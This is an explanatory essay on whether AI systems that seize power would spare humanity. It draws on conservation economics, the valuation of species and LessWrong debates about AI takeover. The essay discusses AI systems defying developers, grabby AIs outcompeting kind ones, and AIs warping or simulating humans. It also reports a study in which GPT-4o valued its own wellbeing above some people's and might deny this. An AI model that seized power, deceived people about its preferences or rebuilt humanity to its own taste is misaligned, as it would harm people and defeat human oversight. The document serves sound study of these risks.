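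The economist Robin Hanson thinks today's surplus wealth is temporary, and he calls this period the "dream time". The LessWrong forum post *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (Raemon, 2025) summarises his argument. For most of history, people lived close to subsistence. When they produced more food, they had more children, until there was again only just enough for everyone. In the last few centuries wealth has grown faster than population, partly because people in industrial countries have fewer children. This leaves a surplus for helping outsiders and putting up beautiful but inefficient buildings. Wildlife conservation seems to be a similar luxury.

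AI systems could end this period much faster than people could. A human population takes decades to double, but an AI system can copy itself as soon as there is a computer to run the copy. If AI systems kept copying themselves until each one earned just enough to pay for its electricity, none of them would have anything left for humans, however large their economy was.

But a society can have a surplus even when most people in it are poor. When there are too many workers for the land, the landowners grow rich. Polish kings and later Russian tsars kept the Białowieża Forest as a hunting ground while most of their subjects were peasants, and this is a large part of why so much of it is still ancient. Similarly, whoever owned the sunlight and the machines could have plenty to spare while billions of AI copies worked for their electricity. So Hanson's argument leaves open the possibility that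 someone could pay for the human habitat, but it suggests the decision might depend on a few owners.

### Whether kind AI actors would lose out

Raemon thinks that even these owners would eventually lose their surplus or stop wanting to spend it on humans. The post deliberately starts from hopeful assumptions: AI systems become powerful gradually, people can mostly control them at first, many of the systems are fairly kind, and an early agreement protects the Earth. But in this scenario, nobody has fully solved the problem of giving AI systems the right values, and no single authority is in charge.

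Digital minds are easy to copy and change, so AI systems would soon differ in what they want. Some would be "grabby", meaning they would try to get as many resources as possible, and they would make copies of themselves that were grabby too. While the solar system still had unused resources, kind and grabby systems could both grow. When those ran out, the grabby ones would own more and could push the others aside, and the agreement to protect the Earth would lose its supporters. Raemon guesses that most biological humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years, or have to give up being human, and that even 80 years is unrealistically long.

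The post compares this to the American treatment of Native Americans. Settlers kept taking land as the United States spread across the continent. Once the country was secure from coast to coast, it made some attempts to give land back, but the land was not particularly good. The United States had the means to be generous much earlier, but it wanted the land while it was still expanding.

Raemon also describes playing *Factorio*, a video game about building factories on a planet where aliens live. Raemon tried not to harm the aliens and gave up a convenient oilfield because it was in the middle of their colony. But the factories' pollution still provoked attacks, and destroying a small alien camp became more and more tempting. A game, especially one that rewards building factories, is weak evidence about what AI actors would do, but this one shows how a well-meaning actor could face the same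 temptation every time it ran short of something.

An AI actor that spends a little on humans would fall behind one that spends nothing, but slowly. Suppose two AI actors start at the same size. One reinvests everything and doubles every year, while the other spends 1% of its yearly output on humans. After one year, the kinder actor is 0.5% smaller than its rival. It takes about 44 doublings to get from today's power use to the whole output of the Sun. By then, the kinder actor would be about 20% smaller and would still own 45% of their combined resources.

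So selection would not remove a small amount of generosity during the expansion, provided each actor could keep what it had. Slowing down to protect the Earth could put a single actor much further behind, as in the example of the month's delay. Kind actors could also lose if grabby ones took their property by force. Raemon accepts that defence may be easier than attack for a while, but doubts that a defence would hold against an actor with the resources of many stars.

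The argument also depends on AI systems' values changing from one generation to the next. Children differ from their parents whatever the parents want, but an AI system can make an exact copy of itself. A careful system could also test each new design to see whether it still cared about humans. This might keep some AI systems kind for a very long time, but it wouldn't stop less careful ones from building grabby successors.

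A patient AI actor might keep its kind values while competing as hard as the grabby ones, then start spending on humans once its position was secure. Selection would not work against such an actor, because it would behave just like its rivals while they were competing. But until then, it would damage the human habitat as much as they did.

### Protection before the damage

AI systems that saw all this coming could agree to prevent it. Raemon accepts that this would probably solve the problem, but only if they agreed while the systems that still cared about such things were strong enough to enforce the agreement. A year might be too long to wait, because if AI systems think hundreds or thousands of times as fast as people, a year would seem like centuries to them, and they could produce many generations of successors in that time.

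Fast thinking also makes an early agreement easier. The passenger pigeon disappeared within a few decades, while lawmakers met for only part of the year and knew little about the bird. Factories take time to build however fast their owners think, so AI systems could discuss a limit on heat for what seemed to them like centuries before industry doubled once. They could also calculate well in advance how much heat the Earth can take. But they might use that time to produce successors that didn't want an agreement before they had made one.

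They would give up least by agreeing to the limit at the start, when their industry would be too small to reach it. People have sometimes protected places this way. In 2018 nine countries and the European Union agreed to keep commercial fishing fleets out of the central Arctic Ocean for at least 16 years. Nobody was fishing there yet, because ice had covered the area for most of the year, so no company had to give up its catch.

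But promising not to use something is easy when nobody can use it yet. Congress protected Yosemite when it thought the land was worthless, then removed protection from part of it when miners and loggers wanted the land. The countries that signed the Arctic agreement have not yet had to turn down a profitable catch.

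## Existence value and which species receive it

People have many practical reasons to conserve nature. Elephants bring tourists, and forests keep rivers clean. AI actors that had no use for humans would have no such reasons to spare them. But people also pay to protect animals they will never see, because they want those animals to exist, and an AI actor might likewise want humans to exist.

Economists largely ignored this motive until John Krutilla published "Conservation Reconsidered" in 1967. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf 2016) describes the old dispute behind it. Gifford Pinchot, an early head of the US Forest Service, wanted to manage nature for the people who used it. John Muir, who founded the Sierra Club, loved wilderness for its own sake, and when asked what rattlesnakes were good for, he answered that they were "good for themselves".

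Economists took Pinchot's side, and at first Krutilla did too. In 1958 he and Otto Eckstein compared plans for damming Hells Canyon, on the Snake River. They counted the electricity, flood control and easier navigation, but treated the canyon's beauty as outside economics.

By 1967 Krutilla thought economists were wrong to leave out the losses of people who never visit a wild place. If these people would give something up to keep a canyon wild, then a dam there takes something from them, and economists should count that loss as an opportunity cost of the dam. He had in mind Muir's followers, to whom the loss of a species brought "a sense of genuine relative impoverishment".

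Krutilla also gave two reasons for leaning towards preservation. People can still dam a wild canyon later, but they can't make it wild again once they have. And technology keeps providing substitutes for timber and minerals, but not for a canyon.

He also saw that private markets would preserve too little. Someone who pays nothing to save a canyon can enjoy its existence as much as someone who pays a lot, so each person is tempted to let others pay. Similarly, AI actors that wanted humans to exist could each rely on the others to limit their factories.

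### Five ways to value an eagle

Existence value is easy to confuse with other reasons for protecting a species. The bald eagle, which the United States nearly lost to hunting and pesticides, shows the differences:

- A birdwatcher drives to a river every winter to see eagles. This is use value.
- A man has never gone to see eagles but would pay a little to keep the chance open, in case he wants to later. This is option value.
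- A grandmother is too frail to travel but wants her grandchildren to be able to see eagles. This is bequest value.
- A woman expects that neither she nor anyone she knows will ever see an eagle, and is still glad that there are some. This is existence value.
- The eagle may also matter in itself, whether or not anybody cares about it. This is its own moral worth, which philosophers often call intrinsic value.

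One person can have several of these reasons at once, and surveys can rarely separate them. Because neither bequest value nor existence value depends on the person's own visits, economists often group them as "nonuse value", as *Natural Resource Damages* (2011) does.

Unlike the rest, moral worth doesn't depend on what anybody wants. If everyone stopped caring about eagles tomorrow, their existence value would fall to zero, but their moral worth would stay the same. That worth can protect them only if somebody recognises it and acts on it. Similarly, humans' moral worth would protect them only from AI actors that cared about it.

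### Asking people what they would pay

Nobody sells the existence of eagles, so it has no market price. Most of economists' estimates of existence value come from a type of survey called contingent valuation. The survey describes a species, a plan to help it and a way of paying, such as a yearly tax. Some surveys then ask people the most they would pay. Others name a price, which varies at random from person to person, and ask whether they would pay it, yes or no, as in a vote.

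Yes-or-no answers can reveal the average without anyone stating a maximum. Suppose 70% of people say yes to $10, 30% to $50 and 10% to $100. The 70% would each pay at least $10, which adds $7 to the average. The 30% would pay at least $40 more, which adds $12, and the 10% at least another $50, which adds $5. So the average is at least $24. With enough different prices, it is the area under a curve:

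average W = ∫ P(t) dt, from t = 0 upwards

Here W is willingness to pay, and P(t) is the share of people who would pay at least t. A few careless answers at high prices can change the average a lot. If the same 10% also said yes to $1,000, the average would rise from $24 to at least $114.

Richardson and Loomis (2009), in *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species*, collected 67 estimates from 31 American studies. These are some of the averages for surveys that asked about yearly payments, in 2006 dollars:

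| Species | Yearly willingness to pay per household |
|---|---|
| Migratory fish in Washington State | $241 |
| Salmon and steelhead trout | $81 |
| Whooping crane | $56 |
| Bald eagle | $39 |
| Silvery minnow | $38 |
| Sea turtle | $19 |
| Striped shiner, a small fish | $8 |

Much of this spread comes from differences in the surveys rather than in the animals. The highest figure is from a single study in which people chose between packages of benefits and costs, a method that raised answers by about $200. The silvery minnow was valued nearly as highly as the eagle, but the people surveyed were in New Mexico, where the minnow lives. Comparisons within one survey are more reliable. In one, Wisconsin households said they would pay $21 a year for the bald eagle and $8 for the striped shiner.

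Other reviews also find that people favour attractive animals. *Public decides worth of endangered species based on looks first* (Hance, 2008) reports on an analysis of 60 studies in which attractiveness mattered most. *The worth of wildlife*, which covers 47 studies from 19 countries, found that people would pay more for popular species and for threatened ones. In some of Richardson and Loomis's models, people would pay two to three times as much for large popular animals as for others, but in another, popularity made no clear difference.

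The amounts people say they would pay for each species become implausible when added together. The United States lists more than 1,600 of its own species as threatened or endangered. A household that paid even $8 a year for each would spend about $13,000 a year, more than a quarter of a typical American income in 2006. Either people would pay much less for each species once they saw the whole list, or their answers measure something other than the value of that species.

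### 2,000 birds or 200,000

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see, and to base the claim on a survey. So it paid for research into whether such surveys work.

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed roughly 1,200 shoppers in two malls. Ducks and other migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and the shoppers wrote down how much they would pay, through higher prices, for wire nets over the ponds to keep the birds out. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000, and another 200,000.

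| Birds saved | Average answer | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

Economic theory predicts that people will pay more for more birds, though nobody expects the amount to rise in proportion, from $80 for 2,000 birds to $8,000 for 200,000. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass this simple test. The answers varied so much that the researchers could have missed a real difference of up to about $37 between the smallest and largest numbers of birds. Even that would be an increase of less than half for a hundred times as many birds.

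*Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) reviews the many explanations for results like this. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people picture one bird soaked in oil and respond to that image, regardless of how many birds they are told about. They may also be paying for the satisfaction of helping a good cause, which feels much the same whether the cause is large or small. Lopes and Kipperberg also surveyed people about preventing oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, but their main analysis was inconclusive about whether size mattered.

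Defenders of the surveys reply that the shoppers also read what share of the birds would die, which was much less than 1%, less than 1%, or about 2%. To someone who cares about ducks as a population, these may all seem like almost nothing. Each shopper also saw only one of the three scenarios. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the study, points out in the foreword to its 2010 edition that people in real markets can compare the alternatives before they choose. People are more sensitive to size in surveys that let them compare, though these surveys may also exaggerate more.

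In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson, who had helped estimate the damage from the *Exxon Valdez* for the State of Alaska, counted more than 30 tests that had asked separate groups about different amounts of a benefit. Most found that people would pay more for more. This is a fair answer to the charge that size never matters, but a survey passes such a test if people offer any more at all, even a tenth more for twice the benefit.

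The argument has not ended. An OECD chapter notes that the economist Jerry Hausman still called the method "hopeless" in 2012, after thousands of studies.

Both sides could be partly right if people care whether a species survives, and perhaps what share of its population survives, but care much less about the number of animals. Richardson and Loomis found that people would pay more for a larger percentage change in a population. In one of their models, doubling the change nearly doubled the payment, while in another, going from a 50% to a 100% change added only about $5 per household.

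### Real payments and votes

Boyle's foreword mentions a review of 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they or similar people paid in cash. The stated amounts were typically 35% too high, a smaller error than critics might expect. But some of the best-known cash tests involved goods such as deer-hunting permits, and hunters have a good idea of what those are worth to them. People have no such experience of paying for the existence of a distant animal.

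Votes are closer to the real decision, because everybody has to pay if the measure passes. In 2020, 50.9% of Colorado voters supported bringing back the grey wolf. The state expected to spend less than a million dollars a year on it, or roughly 25 cents per voter. Denver and Boulder voted heavily for the wolves, while most of the ranching counties where the wolves would live voted against them.

In the same year, 51.9% of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have made it easier to shoot wolves. Four years later, 63% rejected a proposal to give more land and money to biodiversity in general. The two Swiss proposals differed in many ways, so this doesn't prove that voters prefer wolves to beetles. Some voters in both countries surely hoped to see a wolf, or thought wolves would keep deer numbers down. But the results fit the surveys fairly well. Many people will support a famous animal when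 they have to give up little for it, but that support can disappear when they have to give up more.

### Which species get the money

Governments show similar preferences when they spend. Metrick and Weitzman (1996), in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, examined which species the US government chose to protect and how much it spent on each. They found that what they called "visceral" characteristics, such as a species' size and whether people thought of it as a higher form of life, mattered much more than scientific ones, such as how endangered it was and how few close relatives it had. An earlier version, *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation* (1994), names the bald eagle, the Florida scrub jay and the grizzly bear as popular animals that received a lot of attention despite relatively low risk. Eels, wild toads and all plants received very little.

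The public seems to agree with these choices. High Country News reports that Donald Coursey of the University of Chicago asked Americans how important it was to save each of 247 threatened land animals. Eagles, whooping cranes and grizzly bears ranked highest, and rats, bats, beetles and mussels ranked lowest, much as they did in federal spending. A later study, cited in *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions*, found that a species' popularity on the internet affected its federal funding more than the government's priority ranking did.

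Affection may not explain all of this pattern. A panther needs far more land than a spider, so saving it takes more money. Protecting a panther's forest also protects the spiders in it, and a charity may put the panther on its posters for that reason. These reasons could explain why large animals receive more money, but not why species at greater risk don't get priority.

The pattern holds outside the United States. *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guénard, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,600 conservation projects from 1992 to 2016. Vertebrates received 83% of the money, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conservation efforts focus on a few popular species* (2025). Plants and invertebrates received 6.6% each, and fungi and algae together received less than 0.2%.

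Many threatened vertebrates also received little or no money. Amphibians are the most threatened vertebrate group, but *The bias in saving nature* (2025) puts their share of recent funding at 2.5% and falling. More than a thousand species of lizards and snakes are threatened, yet 87% of the money for reptiles went to the seven species of marine turtle, according to *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025), a University of Hong Kong press release. Only about 6% of all threatened species received any money, while 29% of the money went to species of least concern. Some of those species may have been in more danger when the projects began, or may be doing well because of the projects.

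Guénard and colleagues counted only projects by large funders that focused on particular species, so they left out most spending on parks, which also shelter frogs and beetles. The projects they counted received only $1.93 billion over 25 years, or about one cent a year for each person in the world. If every American household really paid $39 a year for bald eagles, that alone would raise more than $4 billion a year. Part of the gap is probably exaggeration in the surveys, and part is the problem Krutilla noticed, that someone who would vote for a $39 tax may still donate nothing when others are free to do the same.

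### A species people want to remove

If people valued the existence of every species, we should expect them to hesitate to wipe out even a horrible one. The New World screwworm is a good test. This fly lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, and its maggots eat the living flesh. An infested cow or deer can die slowly and in great pain, and occasionally a person does too.

Governments have already removed the screwworm from North and Central America, though it recently returned to Central America. They bred huge numbers of flies, sterilised them with radiation and dropped them from aeroplanes, so that wild females mated with sterile males and had no young. The fly survives across most of South America, where this method would probably be too expensive. But scientists have since bred a genetically modified strain whose females die young unless given an antibiotic. This lets breeders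 release only males, which may make it possible to eradicate the species everywhere.

In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (*Science*, 2025), Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, a group of 19 ethicists, biologists and social scientists, asked whether it would be right to drive a species extinct by modifying its genome. Most found the case for eradicating the screwworm compelling. The fly causes great suffering, and North America seems to have done well without it. Hardly anyone is fond of it, so the main argument for keeping it is that every species has some moral worth just by being a species, a claim philosophers dispute.

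The group was more cautious about other pests. Some mosquitoes in the *Anopheles gambiae* complex carry malaria, which kills more than half a million people a year. The group thought people could spare these mosquitoes because eradicating the malaria parasite inside them would be enough. That would also be a deliberate extinction, but they considered it easier to justify. They also opposed any real risk of wiping out rats and house mice worldwide, even to save the island birds these animals eat. Few people love rats, so this caution suggests that some people value species in general, not only attractive ones.

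These are the views of specialists, and the public may care less. Kaebnick and colleagues also suspect that dislike of parasites affects such judgements. Conservationists who rescue a rare animal often kill the parasites that live only on it. They treated the last California condors for lice, which may have wiped out the condor louse.

Existence value can also be negative. A rancher who has lost calves to the screwworm would pay to be rid of it, and an economist using Krutilla's approach would have to subtract that amount from whatever other people would pay to keep it.

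### How few would be enough

The proposal to eradicate the screwworm in the wild would let laboratories keep some flies, so someone who cared only that the species existed would have no reason to object.

Popular animals have also sometimes survived only in captivity. For 36 years the Guam kingfisher lived only in zoos and breeding centres, because introduced snakes had overrun its island. In 2024 biologists released nine of the birds on Palmyra, an atoll thousands of miles away. These biologists, and the people who returned the Arabian oryx to the desert, wanted the animals to live in the wild. It is unclear how much of the public shares this wish, or would notice if a species lived only in cages.

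The motive is at least widespread. In the bird survey, 83% of the shoppers whose answers the researchers kept would pay something for the nets. The small sums need not be a problem for humans. A household that paid $39 a year for eagles would give up about 0.08% of a typical American income in 2006. Greenblatt thinks AI systems would lose only a billionth by preserving the Earth, a share hundreds of thousands of times smaller.

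What the motive attaches to matters more. People favour some species over others, which Yudkowsky and Soares count against the comparison with conservation, and an AI actor might not favour humans. Even if it did, it might want humanity to exist without caring much how many humans there were. If the actor responded to numbers as the shoppers did, it would give up hardly any more to save eight billion people than to save 80 million.

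## Whether AI systems would value humans as they are

Paul Christiano's hope for humans depends on AI systems having some kindness, which he measures by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. Someone with $1 million who would spend at most $1 on this has a kindness of one millionth. Kindness in this sense is different from wanting a species to exist. A zoo director who keeps pandas because visitors love them wants pandas to exist, while a keeper who moves a panda out of an enclosure it hates cares about what that panda wants.

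An AI actor that was kind in this sense would have a reason to spare the human habitat even if it found humans dull, because humans want to keep it. Christiano argued in a 2023 exchange with Soares on LessWrong that AI systems could well be kind enough, but he still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

### What people spend on weaker creatures

Christiano starts from humans, the only known example of highly intelligent minds. He thinks humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the wants of whatever weak creatures were around. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is about $100 million. The RSPCA, a British charity that rescues mistreated animals, alone spends more than that each year.

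A much smaller share might be enough for humans. Greenblatt allows a billionth for preserving the Earth and a trillionth for running people as software. Of today's world output, those shares are about $100,000 and $100 a year. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that people spend more than $100,000 a year on monkeys, and a single large sanctuary can spend more than that. So AI actors that cared about humans only as much as people care about monkeys might still spare the Earth.

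But many monkeys have lost their forests, because the land was worth far more than $100,000 a year to loggers and farmers. Concern on this scale would protect humans only late in an industrial expansion, once sparing them took a tiny share of AI actors' wealth.

People also treat most of the animals in their power badly. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports that people slaughter more than 70 billion farm animals a year, typically after keeping them in overcrowded sheds. Christiano answers that people kill cows because they get something they want from it, and would not do so for an arbitrarily small gain. If he is right, AI actors as kind as humans would probably spare the human habitat if they gained almost nothing by ruining it, but might ruin it if they gained as much as people gain from meat.

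### Whether AI systems would be kind too

Christiano expects AI systems to have messy preferences, as people do. One person may want good food, revenge on a former boss, a tidy garden and a decent life for the neighbour's dog. The more unrelated things a mind wants, the more likely it is that at least one of them is kind. If each of n preferences has the same small chance p of being kind, independently of the others, then

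P(at least one is kind) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an AI system had a thousand independent preferences, each with a 0.1% chance of being kind, the chance that at least one was kind would be 63%. But if all thousand came from a single source, so that either all or none were kind, the chance would still be 0.1%. Christiano accepts that the argument is stronger when the preferences depend less on one another. Nobody knows how many preferences an AI system would have (n) or how likely each would be to be kind (p).

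Christiano also thinks that neither evolution nor training would remove such a small preference. A wolf that spent a millionth of its energy helping rabbits would raise almost exactly as many pups as any other wolf. He finds one counterargument partly convincing. Evolution shaped human feelings before humans were clever enough to notice when kindness didn't benefit them, but developers keep training AI systems as they become more intelligent. He thinks this would matter only if kindness were a real handicap during training, in which case enough training would eventually remove it.

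Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents. Early humans needed to trade favours, couldn't keep exact accounts of who owed what, and lived mostly among allies. They also understood other people by imagining being in their place. An AI system might have none of this history. Christiano replies that a long list of causes makes kindness look less like a single lucky accident that most other minds would probably lack. If many things each contributed a little, another mind would probably have some causes of its own, such as training to please people and to imitate them.

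As Soares paraphrased Christiano's argument, the one known case of a highly intelligent mind turned out kind, so perhaps the next has a 50% chance of being kind too. Arguments about the peculiarities of human history might lower that to 10%, but not to 0.1%. A single case can't support a precise figure, and Christiano claims only that it makes it hard to justify being nearly certain that the next mind won't be kind.

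### Caring that changes its object

Soares accepts that an AI system could keep humans happy with a trillionth of its resources if it cared about their wishes in exactly the right way. He doubts that it would, because there are many other ways to care. It might grant people whatever they asked for, and only those who chose their wishes most carefully would survive. Or it might try to satisfy a baby's preferences and have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

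Soares doesn't think even people are kind in Christiano's sense. He says he might pay $5 to give every fish what it wants, but not if he could use the $5 to help the fish become creatures that understood friendship. Similarly, an AI with some concern for humans might find that the resources it would spend on them could instead produce something close to humans that it liked better.

Christiano thought most people who tried to help a weaker species would try something else if they learned that it hated the help. They could see that the creatures didn't want to be killed without a theory of what the creatures would want after long reflection. Soares was less worried about creatures that object than about creatures that agree to every change and become something they would never have chosen to be. For example, a man might accept a treatment that ended his boredom, then one that ended his grief,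 and after twenty such treatments be someone his younger self would have pitied. By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards thinking that an AI would keep humans alive but warp them.

On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people prefer to save animals they find appealing, and that with good enough technology, many would also want to change the animals they saved. They might alter screwworms and parasitic wasps so that they anaesthetise their victims or lay their eggs in plants. An AI with a similar urge to preserve might keep humans but remove whatever it found abhorrent in them, perhaps loneliness or music.

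People love dogs but have not kept them as they were. There are hundreds of millions of dogs and only a few hundred thousand wolves, but people have bred some dogs with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. A LessWrong commenter observed that the wolves of 20,000 years ago would not have chosen what people have made of their descendants.

Unlike wolves, humans can say what they object to, and an AI system that had read their books would know their objections in advance. It would therefore not harm them out of ignorance, but even kind people sometimes override objections they know about. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay imagined a planet whose inhabitants sincerely wanted to turn themselves and their children into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them by force out of concern for the children, and the inhabitants would consider that a catastrophe.

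Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that concern for existing creatures would survive much thought. People once cared what the gods wanted, and most of those who stopped did so because they concluded that the gods didn't exist, not because they became crueller. An AI system that understood minds far better than people do might decide that "what humans want" was an equally confused idea. Greenblatt objected that, if this applied to all minds, humans who thought long enough would also choose to let humanity die out and use the resources for something else. He finds that implausible, and thinks most people would want to keep alive anyone who wished to live.

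Altered humans would not need the same habitat. An AI actor willing to redesign people could remove their need for farmland, and would then have one less reason to leave the farmland alone.

### Records, simulations and rival claims

Musk's curious AI could satisfy its curiosity without keeping humans alive. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for almost any taste in minds an AI might have, the most fascinating ones to study would not be human. An AI that wanted a record of its origins might preserve people's brains, or a file describing them that it never runs.

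A LessWrong commenter made a similar argument through a fictional future model, GPT-100, which people have begged to spare the Earth. GPT-100 answers that all its predecessors would then want an Earth too, starting with GPT-99. It says it is more impressed by the early hominids who invented fire than by the engineers who built the first language models. It adds that humans did not set Africa aside for the remaining wild primates, and mostly made parks out of land they didn't need. For research, it could simulate humans using a tiny fraction of the Sun's power and reset them to 1999, before AI had influenced them. It would rather spend the energy on helping some GPT-89s in need.

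The speech is partly a joke, but its main point is serious. An AI actor might be generous and still have no particular reason to choose humans. Suppose it gave a millionth of its resources to weak agents, and that preserving the Earth took a billionth. It could support a thousand projects of that size. If there were ten thousand equally deserving candidates, humans would have a one in ten chance of being chosen.

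Another commenter replied that humans differ from the other candidates because they started the whole process, which might matter to an AI that felt gratitude. There is also reason to doubt that humans would face so much competition. Most of the claimants in the speech would need far less than humans would. An old AI model, for example, can survive as a file on a disk and doesn't need a planet. An AI could therefore satisfy these claimants and still have most of the resources it set aside for charity.

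The objection that an AI could simulate humans instead is harder to answer. If an AI only wanted to study or remember humans, simulating them would use fewer resources than sparing the Earth and would probably serve it better. A commenter on the essay for Redwood Research argued that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable could do so much computing that an AI would never leave it to a living body. Greenblatt replied by asking what humans would do if they met aliens who wanted to stay on their planet and not become computers. Would humans do something to them that the aliens considered as bad as death? He thinks humans might well leave them alone. Anyone who cared about the aliens' wishes would accept a simulation as a substitute only if the aliens did.

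### Estimates of the chance

Greenblatt considers a case in which AI systems that defy their developers' intentions have taken nearly all power. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He puts the chance that such a motive would not be enough at about 20%, because the systems might be impatient, locked in a race, or never get round to acting on it. The chance that they would have the motive and that it would be enough is therefore 85% times 80%, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

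Greenblatt's 85% estimate covers both cases in which AI systems care about humans and cases in which they don't but expect someone else to reward them for keeping humans alive. He has in mind rewards from aliens that the AI might meet later, and deals between parties that never meet but can predict each other's choices. When a commenter asked how much of his estimate depended on such trades, he guessed 60%, and he put the chance that the AI itself would be kind enough at roughly half.

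One commenter shared much of his reasoning and reached very different numbers:

| Motive for keeping humans alive | Greenblatt | Commenter |
|---|---|---|
| The AI itself cares about them | roughly 50% | about 1% |
| Any motive, including trade | about 85% | no more than 10–15% |

The commenter thinks that developers could give an AI real concern for humans only if most of their efforts to control its values had worked, in which case it would not have seized power. If only some of those efforts had worked, the AI might fill its computers with crude imitations of people who praised it all day. Greenblatt expects a little concern for existing creatures to appear even if companies do no more than is commercially useful, because people have some of it though nobody aimed for it. A different commenter replied that this was generalising from one intelligent species. The two people who differ by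 a factor of fifty still disagree about how much to infer from that example.

If Greenblatt's 20% also applies to systems that are kind without expecting anything in return, their kindness would be enough about 40% of the time. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, to which the AI would devote over a thousandth of its resources, and which would overcome most of the obstacles. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity. The survivors in his estimate may be living in shelters, so the human habitat must be less likely to survive than people are.

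### Small concern and small shares

A commenter on Greenblatt's essay thinks an AI that cared slightly about humans would not spend even a small share of its resources on them. The commenter compares it to someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of her fruit money on apples. Likewise, a billionth of everything AI systems could ever reach might be a whole galaxy, and an AI would use that galaxy for something it liked better if it could.

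The answer depends on whether the AI gets less out of each extra unit of what it already has. Suppose it divides its resources between an amount h for humans and an amount x for everything else, and a is the small weight it gives to humans. It could try to maximise either of these:

a × h + (1 − a) × x

a × ln(h) + (1 − a) × ln(x)

With the first formula, a unit of resources always adds more value when used for x than for humans, so humans get nothing, whether a is a billionth or a third. With the second, each doubling of x adds the same amount of value, so the best choice is to give humans exactly the share a. If a is a billionth, they get a billionth of the resources.

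Greenblatt says he isn't assuming anything like the second formula. By slight caring, he means that the AI would be willing to give up a small share in the decisions it actually faces. He also says that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The commenter agrees that people and parliaments behave like this, but doubts that a typical AI trained by trial and error would. This seems to be a gap in the argument from small amounts of kindness, because the kindness has to limit what an AI will do, not just be one more goal it weighs against others.

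The same commenter argued that an AI with only a slight preference for sparing the Earth may choose to do so when someone asks, but that a long project would give it many occasions to choose again. If each choice were independent and it chose to spare the Earth 99% of the time, it would have less than a 1% chance of doing so 500 times in a row. An industrial expansion would involve far more than 500 decisions about where to build. The AI could avoid this problem by deciding once and treating the matter as closed, much as a government bans logging in a park instead of deciding about each tree.

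Small motives could also harm humans. An AI might slightly want to make the Earth more beautiful, make its inhabitants more law-abiding, or cure cancer by any means. Since resources would hardly limit it, it could act on these wishes as easily as on kindness. Greenblatt thinks it could satisfy many of them and still keep people alive, but an AI that rebuilt the Earth to its own taste would not spare the human habitat.

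### Training on human writing

Today's AI systems learned from human writing, and their developers then trained them to be helpful, but people in this debate mostly treat an AI as an unknown mind that happens to meet humans.

Another LessWrong commenter argued that this makes some kindness the natural starting point. A language model that has only learned to predict text can imitate the whole range of human behaviour on the internet and in books, from saintly to vicious. Training it to be helpful and harmless seems to make it kinder, but training it to win at other tasks could make it less kind again, especially if seeking power helps it win. The commenter expected such an AI to be about as kind as humans, to within a factor of ten or so.

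Others doubt that a model's kind words reflect the same motives as a person's. Someone who comforts a stranger usually wants the stranger to feel better, but a model may produce the same sentences because training rewarded them, without wanting anything in that sense. Human writing also records how people treat animals, and a model could learn from it that it is acceptable for the strong to use the weak as long as they set aside some protected land.

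Developers have published what they want their models to value. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the *Model Spec* of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, as a formal framework for model behaviour. The 2025 version includes the principle that "Humanity should be in control" of how people use AI and how they shape its behaviour. Human control is a different safeguard from kindness in the AI itself. An AI that obeyed people would spare the human habitat if they told it to, whether or not it cared, but it would also build another power station for any owner who asked.

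Anthropic relies more on character. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and its staff use the document in training. When Anthropic published a new version in January 2026, it said it wanted the models to apply broad principles with good judgement and had kept absolute rules for a few high-stakes cases. It also warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document. So the statements are good evidence of what developers are trying to do, but weaker evidence of what the models value. Wildlife never had anyone trying to shape human values in this way on its behalf.

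### How models rank humans, animals and AI systems

Researchers have tried to measure those values directly. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes an experiment in which 23 language models chose the outcome they preferred from each of many pairs. The researchers used these choices to work out how much each model seemed to value each outcome. The larger models were more consistent. If they preferred A to B and B to C, they almost always preferred A to C.

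To compare different kinds of lives, the researchers varied the numbers and fitted a curve for each kind:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here U is the value the model seems to place on N lives, and a and b depend on the kind of life. The exchange rate between two kinds is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which the model values them equally. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, seemed to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones. It ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. OpenAI presumably did not intend any of this, and the model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

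If an AI actor valued human lives on a logarithmic curve, saving 8 billion people instead of 80 million would add no more value than saving 80 million instead of 800,000. Such an actor might be fairly content with a small remnant of humanity, even though it would be more sensitive to numbers than the shoppers in the bird survey were.

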